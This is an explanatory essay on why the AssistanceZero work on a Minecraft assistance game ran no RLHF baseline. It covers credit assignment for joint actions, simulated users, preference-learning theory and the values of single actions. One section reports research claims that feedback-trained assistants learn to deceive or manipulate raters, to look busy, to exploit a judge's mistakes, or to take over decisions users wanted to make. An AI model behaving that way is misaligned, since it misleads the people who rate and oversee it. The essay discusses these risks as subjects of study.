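# Choosing training baselines for AI assistants in multi-agent assistance games

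## Assistance games and the usual way of training an assistant

An assistance game is a mathematical model of help in which a user and an AI assistant act in the same environment and earn the same reward, but only the user knows the goal on which the reward depends. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) sets such a game in Minecraft, a video game in which players build with cubic blocks. In one recorded episode, the user sees a transparent blueprint of a house and starts to mark out the foundation. The assistant can't see the blueprint, only the blocks in front of it and a record of what the user has done so far. Once the user has outlined the foundation, the assistant starts breaking the blocks inside the outline, and the two dig the foundation together. In another episode, the assistant builds the stone walls one block too tall. The user breaks one of the extra blocks,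 and the assistant helps remove the rest.

The assistant learned to dig during training, without anyone programming it to. To credit a particular training method for this, researchers have to show what other methods would have produced in the same game. A method run for this comparison is called a baseline. For chat assistants, the natural candidate is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. Laidlaw and colleagues judged that RLHF did not fit their game easily, so they did not run it. Whether they were right depends on the details of RLHF and of the game.

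### The formal model

An assistance game is a Markov game, which means that the next state depends only on the current state and on what the two players do in it. Its parts are:

- a set of states $S$;
- a set of actions for the user, $A^H$, and another for the assistant, $A^R$ (H for human, R for robot);
- a set $\Theta$ of possible goal parameters, one of which, $\theta$, fixes what counts as success;
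- a distribution $p(s_1, \theta)$ that supplies the first state and the goal;
- a transition rule $p(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t)$;
- a reward $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$, the same number for both players;
- a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which makes later reward count for less.

The user sees $\theta$, but the assistant never does. $\theta$ can be anything that specifies the task. In the Minecraft game, it is the blueprint. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest that for a coding assistant, it could be a set of tests that the finished program has to pass.

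Each player follows a policy, a rule that assigns a probability to each available action. The user's policy $\pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)$ depends on the current state $s$ and the goal $\theta$. The assistant's policy $\pi_R(a^R \mid h_t)$ depends on the whole history so far, $h_t = (s_1, a^H_1, a^R_1, \dots, s_t)$. The assistant needs the history because past actions are its only evidence about the goal. For example, a gap at the top of a wall looks the same whether nobody has built there yet or the user has just knocked a block out, but the assistant should respond differently in the two cases.

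The quality of a pair of policies is their expected joint return,

$$J(\pi_H, \pi_R) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{t-1} R(s_t, a^H_t, a^R_t; \theta)\right],$$

the discounted sum of shared reward over $T$ steps, averaged over goals, starting states and the players' random choices. Nothing in $J$ records which player earned the reward. That is deliberate, since the point is to get the house built, but it causes a good deal of trouble for anyone who wants to score the assistant separately.

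The model has two main predecessors. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) described "hidden-goal" decision problems, in which an assistant sees the state of the world and the user's actions but not the user's goal. The assistant and the user take turns, and the assistant can always do nothing. An earlier conference version used the same idea under the name "assistant POMDP". In both, the user is part of the environment and follows a fixed policy, not necessarily a good one, which the assistant has to work around.

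*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) treats the user as a player in the game. This changes what counts as good behaviour, because a player who knows the goal has a reason to teach it. In the paper's example, the user can make two items, in any mix of paperclips and staples. The assistant then makes either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. Each paperclip is worth $\theta$ and each staple $1-\theta$.

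Suppose that $\theta = 0.52$, a slight preference for paperclips. A user who acts as though alone makes two paperclips, worth 1.04. The assistant infers that the user prefers paperclips and makes 90 of them, which adds 46.8. A user who makes one of each item instead immediately gives up 0.04, but if the assistant takes this as a sign of near-indifference, it makes 50 of each, worth 50. The second user ends up about three points ahead, although their choice looks like a small mistake in isolation. How people act therefore depends partly on the assistant they think they have, and recordings of people working alone don't show this effect.

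Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the assistant's belief (the probabilities it assigns to the possible values of $\theta$). An ideal assistant can therefore act on the state and belief without remembering the whole history. Planning is still hard, because Fern and colleagues showed that planning for a hidden goal is PSPACE-complete even when the environment contains no randomness, and no efficient general algorithm is known for PSPACE-complete problems.

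For training, Laidlaw and colleagues return to the simpler arrangement. They fix a simulated user, a model that stands in for the human, and look for the assistant policy with the highest $J$ against it, called a best response to that user. Fixing the user's policy leaves only one decision-maker, in a world it can only partly observe, so the two-player game becomes a single-agent partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which they call the assistance POMDP. However, a best response to the simulated user can be a poor response to a person who behaves differently.

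### The Minecraft Building Assistance Game

Laidlaw and colleagues report that earlier experiments with assistance games had around ten possible goals or fewer and used small two-dimensional grids, with tasks such as collecting lemons or gemstones. An assistant can handle a game of that size by listing the possible goals and ruling them out one by one. That is not feasible in the Minecraft Building Assistance Game (MBAG), which has roughly $10^{400}$ possible goals.

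The world is a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations, each holding one of ten block types, including air. A player can do nothing, move one step in any of six directions, break a block, or place a block of a chosen type at a chosen location. Laidlaw and colleagues count over 20,000 possible actions. That figure seems to include actions for handing blocks to the other player, which exist only in another version of the game; without them there are 12,107. Most actions are unavailable at any moment because players have a short reach and can't break air. An episode lasts at most 1,500 steps. Each player can see what the other does, but they have no other way to communicate.

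The goals are houses from the CraftAssist dataset, whose participants built whatever house they liked. Laidlaw and colleagues shrank some of the larger houses to fit the grid and kept the test houses separate from the training houses, so the assistant is always tested on houses it has not seen. Real houses have regularities (walls continue, roofs are often symmetrical), and without these the assistant could not infer the goal from among so many possibilities. How much the assistant needs to know about the house also varies over an episode. It can help dig a foundation knowing hardly anything, but it needs to know a lot to choose the final decorations, and if it guesses at them it will mostly be wrong.

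The reward counts progress towards the blueprint. Let $d(s,\theta)$ be the edit distance between the current blocks and the goal, meaning the smallest number of place and break actions that would turn one into the other. If the players' actions lead from state $s$ to state $s'$, the reward is

$$R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) = d(s,\theta) - d(s',\theta).$$

A correct place or break action earns +1, an incorrect one earns −1, and moving earns 0. (Laidlaw and colleagues print the two distances in the opposite order, which would reward mistakes, but their description of +1 and −1 makes the intention clear.) The reward is less clear for placing a block of the wrong type where the house needs a block. By the edit-distance rule it should be −1, since someone will have to break the block before placing the right one, but an appendix on training details lists it as 0.

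Without discounting, these rewards sum over an episode to the distance at the start minus the distance at the end. If the user would have finished the house alone, the sum is the same with an excellent assistant as with an idle one. With discounting, an assistant can increase the total by getting correct blocks into place sooner. At the discount factor Laidlaw and colleagues used, $\gamma = 0.95$, a correct block is worth half as much if it is placed about 14 steps later.

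Because the reward does not separate the players, Laidlaw and colleagues report three other measures:

- the share of the goal structure complete at the end of the episode;
- the number of place and break actions that the user took;
- the share of the goal structure that the assistant built.

None of these measures is enough on its own. User actions fall when the assistant does useful work, but also when the user gets less done. The share of the goal completed can stay high while the assistant contributes nothing, or while the user spends half the episode repairing its errors. The assistant's own share measures its contribution most directly, and is negative when the assistant does more damage than building, but it doesn't reward staying out of the user's way. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore also had the simulated user play alone. A good assistant should keep the share of the goal completed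 at least as high as in solo play while reducing the number of actions the user takes. In their study with human participants, each person built the same house with and without assistants, so the researchers could divide the number of actions a person took with help by the number the same person took alone. Participants also rated each assistant's helpfulness from 1 to 5.

### How chat assistants learn

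Developers of chat assistants start instead with a pretrained language model, which has learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. This model can continue a document, but it isn't particularly likely to answer a question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of a question about the capital of France, which a pretrained model may well follow with questions about the capitals of Germany and Italy, since lists of questions are common on the web.

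In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on requests paired with good responses and learns to imitate the responses. The objective is still next-token prediction, but developers compute the loss only on the response, so the model isn't trained to predict what users write. SFT needs someone to demonstrate good behaviour, and it has no way to represent that one acceptable answer is better than another.

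RLHF supplies that. People see two responses to the same prompt and pick the one they prefer, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict their choices. The standard way to turn choices into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that every item has a hidden positive strength $p$ and that a judge prefers item $i$ to item $j$ with probability $p_i/(p_i+p_j)$. Writing each strength as $p = e^{r}$ gives

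$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_i-r_j)}},$$

or $\sigma(r_i-r_j)$ for short, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a probability.

If two responses have equal scores, the judge is equally likely to pick either. The judge picks the higher-scoring response about 73% of the time when it leads by one point, and about 88% when it leads by two. Only the difference between the scores matters, so adding ten points to every score doesn't change these probabilities. For a prompt $x$ with a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$, training adjusts the reward model $r$ to make the observed choice likely, by minimising $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$ over all comparisons.

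In the last stage the assistant writes responses to fresh prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards responses that score well. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for human judgement, and a model that chases its scores too hard ends up exploiting the imperfections. Developers therefore usually subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$:

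$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big),$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Lambert reports that InstructGPT, the OpenAI model whose methods ChatGPT took over, used comparisons on about 33,000 prompts for its reward model and about 31,000 prompts for the final stage.

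That objective has no time index $t$. The assistant responds to a prompt from a dataset, the reward model scores the complete response, and the episode ends. The response may be hundreds of tokens long, but the algorithm treats it as a single action with a single reward, usually without discounting. The response doesn't affect the next prompt, which also comes from the dataset. Researchers call this a bandit problem. An MBAG episode, by contrast, can last 1,500 steps, and a second player acts throughout in ways that depend on what the assistant has just built.

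The one-step form is a convention of language-model training, not part of the definition of RLHF. In the 2017 work by Christiano and colleagues that helped found the field, people compared short clips of behaviour in simulated control tasks and games, and each clip contained many actions. Lambert notes that multi-turn conversation also permits a longer horizon. The one-step form suits chat well enough because a reader can often judge a single answer on its own.

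Developers also now use more than the three-stage recipe. In Lambert's account of practice in 2026, RLHF is one of several components. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics and code, is now also a large part of training, and some developers train a set of specialist models and then distil them into one. "RLHF" in the older sense is one well-understood stage, so beating it would not show that a method beats the full training of a current commercial assistant.

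### What a baseline is for

If an assistant builds a quarter of a house, we can't judge that result without a comparison, and what the result shows depends on the comparison we choose. The lowest baseline is the user playing alone, and an assistant that does no better than that isn't helping. The highest is an assistant that already knows the goal. Fern and colleagues measured how far their methods fell short of such an oracle, which shows how much performance is lost because the goal is hidden. For games that repeat many times, Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues use a related baseline in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*, the best pair of policies that the two players could have picked in hindsight. These comparisons show how well an assistant performs, but not whether another way of training it would have done as well.

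Such a comparison needs a baseline. Fern and colleagues tested their general method on a computer desktop, where the assistant offered shortcuts to the folder a user was looking for. It compared favourably with an existing program hand-coded for the same job. Laidlaw and colleagues had no existing MBAG assistant to compare with, so they built their own baselines. They trained one assistant with PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm, and others by imitation, modelled on pretraining and SFT. They also ran their own assistant without the tree search it normally plans with, because a method that does more computation before each action might perform better for that reason alone.

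Researchers who build their own baselines may be tempted to build them badly or stop improving them early. Doing so inflates the margin between methods and also weakens the conclusion. If the baseline for method B has the wrong learning rate, too little data, or a reward that teaches it to stand still, the experiment shows only that method A beats this attempt at method B. Baseline results can vary widely with configuration. In MBAG, Laidlaw and colleagues tried 21 configurations of PPO with one simulated user, and the share of the house that the assistant built ranged from −14.4% to 7.2%. They reported the best of these in their main comparison. Reporting the worst would have made their own method look far more impressive.

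They took similar care over SFT, testing 540 combinations of settings over 100 episodes each, then re-running the best 20 over 1,000 episodes to avoid choosing one that had scored well by luck. Baselines often get less effort than this, and it makes poor tuning an unlikely explanation for the results. But tuning can't make up for missing data, so a well-tuned baseline can still be weak, and the expert demonstrations used to train the SFT assistant came from nine recorded episodes.

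Leaving out a baseline causes a different problem, because readers can then only infer how the method would compare with it. *AssistanceZero* presents assistance games as an alternative to RLHF, but its experiments compare them with PPO, pretraining and SFT. Laidlaw and colleagues showed that their method beats those baselines. The inference that it would also beat RLHF in the same game is only as strong as their reasons for thinking that the comparison was impractical and that SFT could stand in for RLHF.

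## Why standard RLHF does not carry over directly to joint action

### The published argument

Laidlaw and colleagues explain in a single paragraph why they ran no RLHF baseline. Step by step, the argument is:

1. Researchers usually formulate RLHF for a single agent.
2. MBAG has a second agent, the user, which would make standard techniques difficult to apply.
3. With language models, raters compare conversations that differ only in the assistant's last message.
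4. The equivalent in MBAG would be to compare single assistant actions taken after the same history.
5. Single actions are hard to judge. More than half of an assistant's actions are usually movements, and it is unclear whether moving left is more useful than moving up.
6. SFT alone often brings a language model close to the performance of RLHF, so an SFT baseline can take its place.

Steps 1 and 2 are separate from the argument that a single action, such as a step to the left, is hard to judge. Steps 1 and 2 would apply even if raters compared whole episodes, and single actions would be hard to judge even if the assistant were building alone, so answering one argument would not answer the other. Laidlaw and colleagues write only that RLHF is "not easily applicable" to MBAG, which leaves open the possibility that someone could apply it. The difficulty of judging single actions and the use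 of SFT as a substitute need separate treatment, since the question here is whether the user's presence is a problem in itself.

In RLHF for chat assistants, people write prompts and rate responses, but they don't act while the assistant is acting. In MBAG, the user and the assistant act at the same time. The result a rater sees is therefore partly the user's work, which makes it harder to learn a reward for the assistant. A person or program also has to play the user throughout the assistant's training.

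### Credit for a joint result

Suppose a rater compares two short segments of play, scored by MBAG's rule of +1 for a right block and −1 for a wrong one.

| Segment | User's blocks | Assistant's blocks | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | five right (+5) | one wrong (−1) | +4 |
| B | two right (+2) | one right (+1) | +3 |

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a rater who judges progress on the house will choose A about 73% of the time, because A leads by one point. A rater who judges only the assistant's block would choose B about 88% of the time, because B leads by two points on that measure. If developers treat the first rater's label as a judgment of the assistant, they will train it to place wrong blocks.

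The label is correct, since the house progressed further in A. But the difference came from the user's three extra blocks, so crediting the assistant for it is a mistake.

A defender of RLHF can reply that the user's variation averages out over many comparisons. Suppose researchers restart the game many times from the same state, with the same blueprint and simulated user, and the user is equally likely to place two or five correct blocks whichever assistant is playing. The better assistant's segment then leads by five points in a quarter of comparisons and by two in half, and it trails by one in the rest. Overall, the rater chooses the better assistant about 76% of the time. One label is unreliable, but a majority of 25 labels would be right more than 99% of the time. The user's variation shrinks the apparent gap between the assistants from 2 points to about 1.1 but doesn't reverse their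 order.

Averaging works here because chance variation in the user's behavior doesn't depend on which assistant is playing. That may not hold in recordings of ordinary sessions. If one assistant happened to play with the fastest builders, collecting more of the same recordings would only make the wrong conclusion look more secure. Real people also remember their last attempt, so they can't easily be restarted the way a simulated user can. In their human study, Laidlaw and colleagues therefore used each participant's first attempt at the house as practice and put the other four in random order.

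An assistant can change what the user contributes. If it clears the ground and the user can then place five blocks instead of two, the three extra blocks are a result of its help. A rater who looks only at the assistant's own blocks will miss those three, which a rater judging the joint result would count, so removing the user's work from the label is not obviously an improvement.

The reward model can also help separate the user's contribution from the assistant's. In *Preference-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) train a model that scores each agent's actions, fitting it so that the team's total score predicts which of two recorded episodes a judge prefers. If the user's and the assistant's block placements vary independently across enough comparisons, such a model can learn that a wrong block loses a point no matter who places it.

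The confusion over credit therefore means RLHF needs more comparisons, but it doesn't rule RLHF out. Even a reward model that predicted the joint score exactly would just reproduce MBAG's shared reward, and the assistant would still have to work out which of its own actions had helped, as it would under any method that trains on the shared reward.

### Treating the user as part of the environment

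The claim that a second agent is an obstacle also sits awkwardly with how Laidlaw and colleagues train their own assistants. They fix the user's policy and solve the assistance POMDP that remains, relying on a 2020 result by Shah and colleagues. To derive the POMDP from the game, take the two-player transition rule and average over what the user might do:

$$P(s' \mid s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; p(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R).$$

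The same step works for the reward:

$$r(s, \theta, a^R) = \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta)\; R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta).$$

In these formulas, the user's action is a source of randomness in the environment rather than a decision. The full state of the new problem is the pair $(s, \theta)$, and the assistant observes $s$ and the user's past actions. *AvE* (2020), a proposal for assistants that increase what a user is able to bring about, uses the same method for a user whose policy the assistant doesn't know, treating the effects of the user's actions as part of the environment's transitions.

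Once the problem has this form, researchers can run any single-agent method on it, including RLHF. Raters would compare clips of the assistant playing with the simulated user, and the remaining stages would run as they do for chat. Laidlaw and colleagues already do most of this by running PPO, a single-agent algorithm, with the user's actions sampled from a fixed model, though their reward comes from the blueprint instead of from raters. PPO did badly in MBAG, but researchers can run it with a second player whether the reward comes from the blueprint or is learned.

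Work on conversational assistants supports the same conclusion. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) describes assistants trained over whole conversations with a simulated user, where the reward is the average rating across the turns. This is not RLHF in the strict sense, because the ratings came from the simulator or a separate judge model, not from people. But training still involved a second agent, the simulated user, and the presence of a second agent was the obstacle in step 2.

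The reduction requires someone to supply the user's policy. RLHF for chat avoids this because real people wrote the prompts and training does not need to predict what they would say next. Laidlaw and colleagues list the need for a user model as a difficulty that assistance games have and RLHF does not, but an RLHF baseline in MBAG would have it too.

Multi-turn training can do worse than single-turn training if the user model is poor. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) compares single-turn training on real conversation histories with multi-turn training on simulated users, keeping the judges, scoring rubric and learning algorithm the same. Multi-turn training consistently matched or beat single-turn training only when the simulator was sufficiently human-like. One of the benchmarks, WildBench, favors single-turn training because both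 involve writing one response to a fixed conversation.

Laidlaw and colleagues, however, had already built a simulated user to train AssistanceZero, and an RLHF baseline could have used the same one. The baseline would also have needed judgements, from people or from a program that imitates them, and a decision about what the judges should compare.

### Users who respond to the assistant

The reduction assumes that the user follows a fixed rule, but the user's behaviour can still change if the rule describes how they learn. A model of the user can include such a rule. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (2019) studies users who are still learning which of several options gives the most reward. An assistant with the right model of this learning brought most simulated users closer to the best possible result, but one that assumed users were already nearly optimal could leave them worse off than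 no assistance.

A user whose policy depends on the assistant's policy is harder to model. A person who notices that the assistant finishes any wall they start may start walls and leave them unfinished. Each update to the assistant then changes how the user behaves, so the assistant is always training with a slightly outdated model of the user.

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) uses a block-building game to show how badly a best response to the wrong model of the user can turn out. Two blocks are already stacked. The user places a third, then the assistant places the last. The user wants either a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall shape, which needs one at the side and one on top. The assistant assumes that the user acts as though alone. Under that assumption, a user who wants the wide shape always places a block at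 the side, while a user who wants the tall shape does so half the time, because either block can go first.

Let $b$ be the probability that the assistant initially gives to the wide shape. After the user places a block at the side, Bayes' rule raises it to

$$\frac{b}{b + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-b)} = \frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

If $b = 0.2$, the new probability is one third. The assistant still assigns the tall shape a higher probability, so it puts the last block on top and completes that shape. If the user puts a block on top instead, the assistant adds one at the side, which also completes the tall shape. Whenever $b$ is below one third, a user who wants the wide shape cannot get it. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac describe this assistant as incorrigible in the short term.

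The shared score doesn't show who made a mistake. The total is 0 whether the user places a correct block and the assistant a wrong one, or the other way around.

Their remedy is for the assistant to assume that the user anticipates how a naive assistant would respond. A user who wanted the tall shape would then place a block on top to avoid ambiguity, so a block at the side signals the wide shape. As the assumed user becomes more rational, the assistant's confidence in the wide shape approaches certainty. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that one round of this reasoning gives an optimal pair of policies in games they call action-separable, where each goal has its own signals and sending them does not reduce the reward. MBAG can't be such a game, because it has far more goals than actions, so most goals could not have an action to themselves.

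Park, Han and colleagues (2025), in *MAPoRL*, a method for training several language models together, use a toy game to argue that training one agent against a fixed partner discourages collaboration. In each turn, a player either collaborates or works independently. Working independently pays more straight away ($R_{\text{ind}} > R_{\text{col}}$), but once the players have collaborated enough, both receive a higher reward $R_{\text{syn}}$ from then on. In a two-turn version, a player whose partner collaborates with probability $\pi$ should collaborate if

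$$\pi\,(R_{\text{syn}} - R_{\text{ind}}) \ge R_{\text{ind}} - R_{\text{col}}.$$

Park and colleagues state this condition for a game in which one collaborative action is enough, but it fits a game in which both players must collaborate in the first turn. With $R_{\text{syn}} = 1$, $R_{\text{ind}} = 0.5$ and $R_{\text{col}} = 0.3$, collaborating is worthwhile only if the partner collaborates at least 40% of the time.

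Park and colleagues then computed policies for games of 10 and 20 turns. Even with a fixed partner who collaborated 50%, 60% or 70% of the time, the best response tended to avoid collaboration. When they optimised both players together, the two collaborated far more.

In this game, each player earns an individual reward, so a player deciding whether to collaborate considers its own loss but ignores the partner's gain. An assistant in an assistance game counts both. If the players in the two-turn example shared the sum of their rewards, collaborating would be worthwhile at rates of 20% and above, instead of 40%. Sharing the reward therefore weakens the effect but doesn't remove it, because an assistant paired with a simulated user who never responds to cooperation still has no reason to cooperate.

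Training both players together also has limits. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues analyse a one-step game repeated over many rounds, each with a goal that only the user sees. The user acts, the assistant sees the action and responds, and both receive the same reward. If the user's rule for choosing actions never changed, the assistant could learn the best response to each action separately. When both players can change, they have to agree on what each action means, and the number of possibilities grows very quickly with the number of actions. With ten actions each, the assistant alone has $10^{10}$ possible policies.

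Ananthakrishnan and colleagues give efficient learning algorithms for both players. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of policies would have earned. They also prove that no efficient algorithm can guarantee a larger fraction, given a standard assumption in complexity theory. This is a worst-case limit, and particular games may be much easier. The limit is not specific to RLHF, because it holds even when the assistant observes the true reward after every round, which gives it more information than noisy ratings of that reward would. The guarantee requires the user to follow the prescribed algorithm, which real users won't.

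AssistanceZero has no advantage over RLHF here, because it also learns a best response to a fixed simulated user. Laidlaw and colleagues reduced the problem somewhat by taking half of the recordings used to build their simulated user from sessions with a human assistant. The simulated user therefore reflects how people behave when they have help, although the help came from an expert.

### What the comparisons have to cover

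Some theory also addresses learning from preferences when several agents act, using a fixed dataset of recorded episodes. Each comparison between episodes has one label per agent, showing which episode that agent prefers. The aim is to find a Nash equilibrium, a set of policies in which no player can do better by changing only their own. With a single agent, the recordings only need to cover the optimal policy well, provided that the algorithm is pessimistic about behaviour it has no data on. Zhang and colleagues prove that with several agents, the recordings must cover the equilibrium and also show what happens when any one player departs from it, a condition known as unilateral coverage.

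The proof uses two small zero-sum games in which each player has two actions. The data contain only two of the four action combinations, and both have a payoff of 0.5 in both games. One is the equilibrium of the first game and the other is the equilibrium of the second, but only the two missing combinations would show which game the players are in. *Corruption-Robust Offline Two-Player Zero-Sum Markov Games* (2024) reports the same need for unilateral coverage in zero-sum games where the data contain rewards instead of preferences.

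This counterexample depends on opposed interests, so it doesn't carry over to a shared reward. If both players earn the same reward and one algorithm chooses for both, they are equivalent to a single agent with a larger set of actions. The best combination of actions is an equilibrium because neither player can gain by leaving it, and recordings that cover it are enough for the same reason as before. An assistance game with a fixed user is also a single-agent problem. The recordings would have to cover the best assistant's behaviour with that user, which is demanding, but the impossibility result doesn't apply.

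Zhang and colleagues' experiments are more relevant to MBAG because some are cooperative. In Overcooked, two agents move around a grid and handle objects together. In Reference, each of two agents has to reach a landmark that only the other agent knows at first, so both have a hidden goal. Zhang and colleagues generated the preference labels from the episodes' scores and varied only the mixture of recordings. The table gives the average final scores (higher is better).

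| Recordings | Overcooked | Reference |
|---|---|---|
| Equal parts: all expert, one player weaker, all partly trained, all random | 238.89 | −18.89 |
| Half all expert, a quarter one player weaker, a quarter all random | 221.80 | −18.80 |
| Three quarters all expert, a quarter all random | 35.26 | −18.80 |
| All expert | 3.36 | −28.97 |

Agents trained only on expert play scored almost nothing in Overcooked, probably because comparing two good episodes gives the reward model very little to learn from. Replacing a quarter of the recordings with random play was enough to fix the problem in Reference, but Overcooked also needed episodes in which one player was weaker than the other. The mix of recordings made almost no difference in Spread, a simpler game in which agents must cover a set of landmarks.

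An RLHF baseline for MBAG would need different data from an SFT baseline. SFT needs recordings of an expert helper, but comparing these with each other would give a reward model little contrast. The reward model would also need examples of mediocre and bad assistants working with a competent user. Once researchers have a simulated user, they can easily produce these examples by pairing it with half-trained assistants.

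*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) extends the theory to datasets in which an attacker has altered a fraction $\epsilon$ of the comparisons. If the data cover every relevant policy, the resulting error is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$. If they have only unilateral coverage, the guarantee weakens to $\sqrt{\epsilon}$. Ignoring constants, 1% of bad labels would contribute an error of around 0.01 in the first case and 0.1 in the second. The dataset again has one label for each agent, but under a shared reward these labels express the same underlying preference, so they do not provide the separate judgment of the assistant that was missing from the comparison of segments A and B.

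### Impractical, or aimed at the wrong thing

In their introduction, Laidlaw and colleagues argue that RLHF rewards the wrong behaviour even where it is easy to run. Raters can be fooled into approving of unhelpful actions, and training on their approval encourages deception or manipulation. For this they cite Lang and colleagues (2024), *When Your AIs Deceive You*, and Williams and colleagues (2025), *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They also argue that an assistant trained to produce highly rated single responses has no incentive to ask clarifying questions or to hedge when it is unsure what the user wants.

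These complaints have opposite implications for the choice of baselines. If RLHF is impractical in MBAG, that is a reason to leave it out, although its performance then remains untested. The claim that RLHF rewards the wrong behaviour is a reason to include it, because it is a prediction about what an RLHF assistant would do, and running one would test it.

MBAG would be a poor test of deception because a rater who can see the blueprint can check every block against it, and the assistant can't write a persuasive message. The assistant might still learn to look busy, which could impress a rater who watches short clips, but that is much less deceptive than a chatbot convincing someone of a false answer.

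The players can't talk, but the assistant can ask a question by placing a block and seeing whether the user breaks it. Suppose the assistant sees a 40% chance that the wall should be one block higher, and ten more blocks depend on the answer. Placing a trial block has an expected immediate reward of $0.4 - 0.6 = -0.2$, which is worse than doing nothing. But if the user's response settles the question, the assistant can confidently place or omit the other ten. A rater who scored only the action's expected immediate result would mark it down, although a longer clip could show the rater what it achieved. This problem comes from comparing single steps, which human feedback doesn't require.

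Deception is a more basic problem, because an assistant can still fool a rater who sees a longer clip. Laidlaw and colleagues answer that the reward in an assistance game depends on the user's actual goal rather than on anyone's approval. This is true in MBAG, where the researchers know the blueprint. For language models, they suggest giving a second model a description of the task and having it judge, at the end of a conversation, whether the assistant completed it. They expect this to reduce the incentive to deceive, since fooling the simulated user would not fool the judge. But the judge would also make mistakes, and an assistant trained on its verdicts could learn to exploit them. Outside games with a known blueprint, the difference between RLHF and assistance games therefore depends partly on how much the judge knows.

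*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) argues that imitating experts and reinforcement learning on an inferred reward both tend to produce agents that complete tasks on their own, when they should sometimes step aside and leave important decisions to the person. This objection also applies to assistance games. MBAG's reward has no term for leaving decisions to the user, so an assistant is not penalized for building the part of the house that the user had been looking forward to building.

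## What it takes to judge a single assistant action

Laidlaw and colleagues use moving left versus moving up as an example of a hard comparison. Neither move earns any reward by itself. One may still be better because it takes the assistant towards a place where it can soon help, but a rater who sees only the move has to work out what will happen next.

Judging a single assistant action is hard for two reasons. The difference between two possible actions may be real but too small for people to detect reliably. The rater and the assistant may also know different things, in which case training on accurate labels can produce the wrong behaviour.

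### Action value and advantage

The action value, written $Q$, is the expected future reward after one action, including everything that follows from it. Suppose that the user's policy $\pi_H$ is fixed and that the assistant will follow a policy $\pi$ after the action in question. Then

$$Q^{\pi}(h, a^R) = \sum_{\theta} b(\theta \mid h) \sum_{a^H} \pi_H(a^H \mid s, \theta) \sum_{s'} p(s' \mid s, a^H, a^R)\,\big[R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta) + \gamma V^{\pi}(h')\big].$$

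Here $b(\theta \mid h)$ is the assistant's belief about the goal after history $h$, and $h'$ is $h$ extended by one step. The value $V^{\pi}(h')$ is the expected future reward from $h'$, averaged over the actions the assistant might take there.

The formula depends on four things that a rater can't see in a single move:

- the assistant's belief about the goal, $b$;
- the user's next actions, which come from $\pi_H$;
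- the assistant's continuation policy, $\pi$;
- the horizon, meaning how many steps remain and how heavily $\gamma$ discounts them.

The assistant also needs a model of the user's policy to infer the goal from the user's past actions.

The advantage of an action is its value compared with the assistant's average from the same point:

$$A^{\pi}(h, a^R) = Q^{\pi}(h, a^R) - V^{\pi}(h).$$

A positive advantage means the action is better than what the assistant would typically do. If the assistant follows the best possible policy, its best action has an advantage of 0 and every worse action has a negative advantage.

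AssistanceZero estimates $Q$ for candidate actions by searching ahead with predicted goals and predicted user actions, so it never needs a person to judge whether moving left is better than moving up. An RLHF baseline that compared single actions would need people to make the same estimate unaided.

### Left, up or wait

Suppose a house needs one more block. The assistant gives probability 0.6 to a site on its left and 0.4 to a site above it. Each site is one move from the assistant and two moves from the other site, and the assistant has to be at a site to place a block there. The user acts at the same time as the assistant, and their first action will reveal which site is right. A correct placement earns 1, with a discount factor of 0.9, so at step $t$ it is worth $0.9^{t-1}$.

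If the assistant moves left and the block belongs there, it can place the block at step 2, for a value of 0.9. If the block belongs at the upper site, the assistant spends steps 2 and 3 travelling and places it at step 4, for a value of $0.9^3 = 0.729$. Therefore

$$Q(\text{left}) = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.729 = 0.832,$$

$$Q(\text{up}) = 0.4 \times 0.9 + 0.6 \times 0.729 = 0.797.$$

An assistant that waits will know the right site after step 1. It moves there at step 2 and places the block at step 3, so $Q(\text{wait}) = 0.9^2 = 0.810$ whichever site is right.

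Moving left is best, followed by waiting and then moving up, though all three give an immediate reward of 0. This order changes easily, as the table shows for some variations on the example.

| Situation | Left | Wait | Up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.832 | 0.810 | 0.797 |
| The rater knows that the upper site is right | 0.729 | 0.810 | 0.900 |
| The assistant never turns back after a wrong move | 0.540 | 0.810 | 0.360 |
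| The user will place the block at step 3 if nobody has yet | 0.864 | 0.810 | 0.846 |
| The episode ends after step 2 | 0.540 | 0 | 0.360 |

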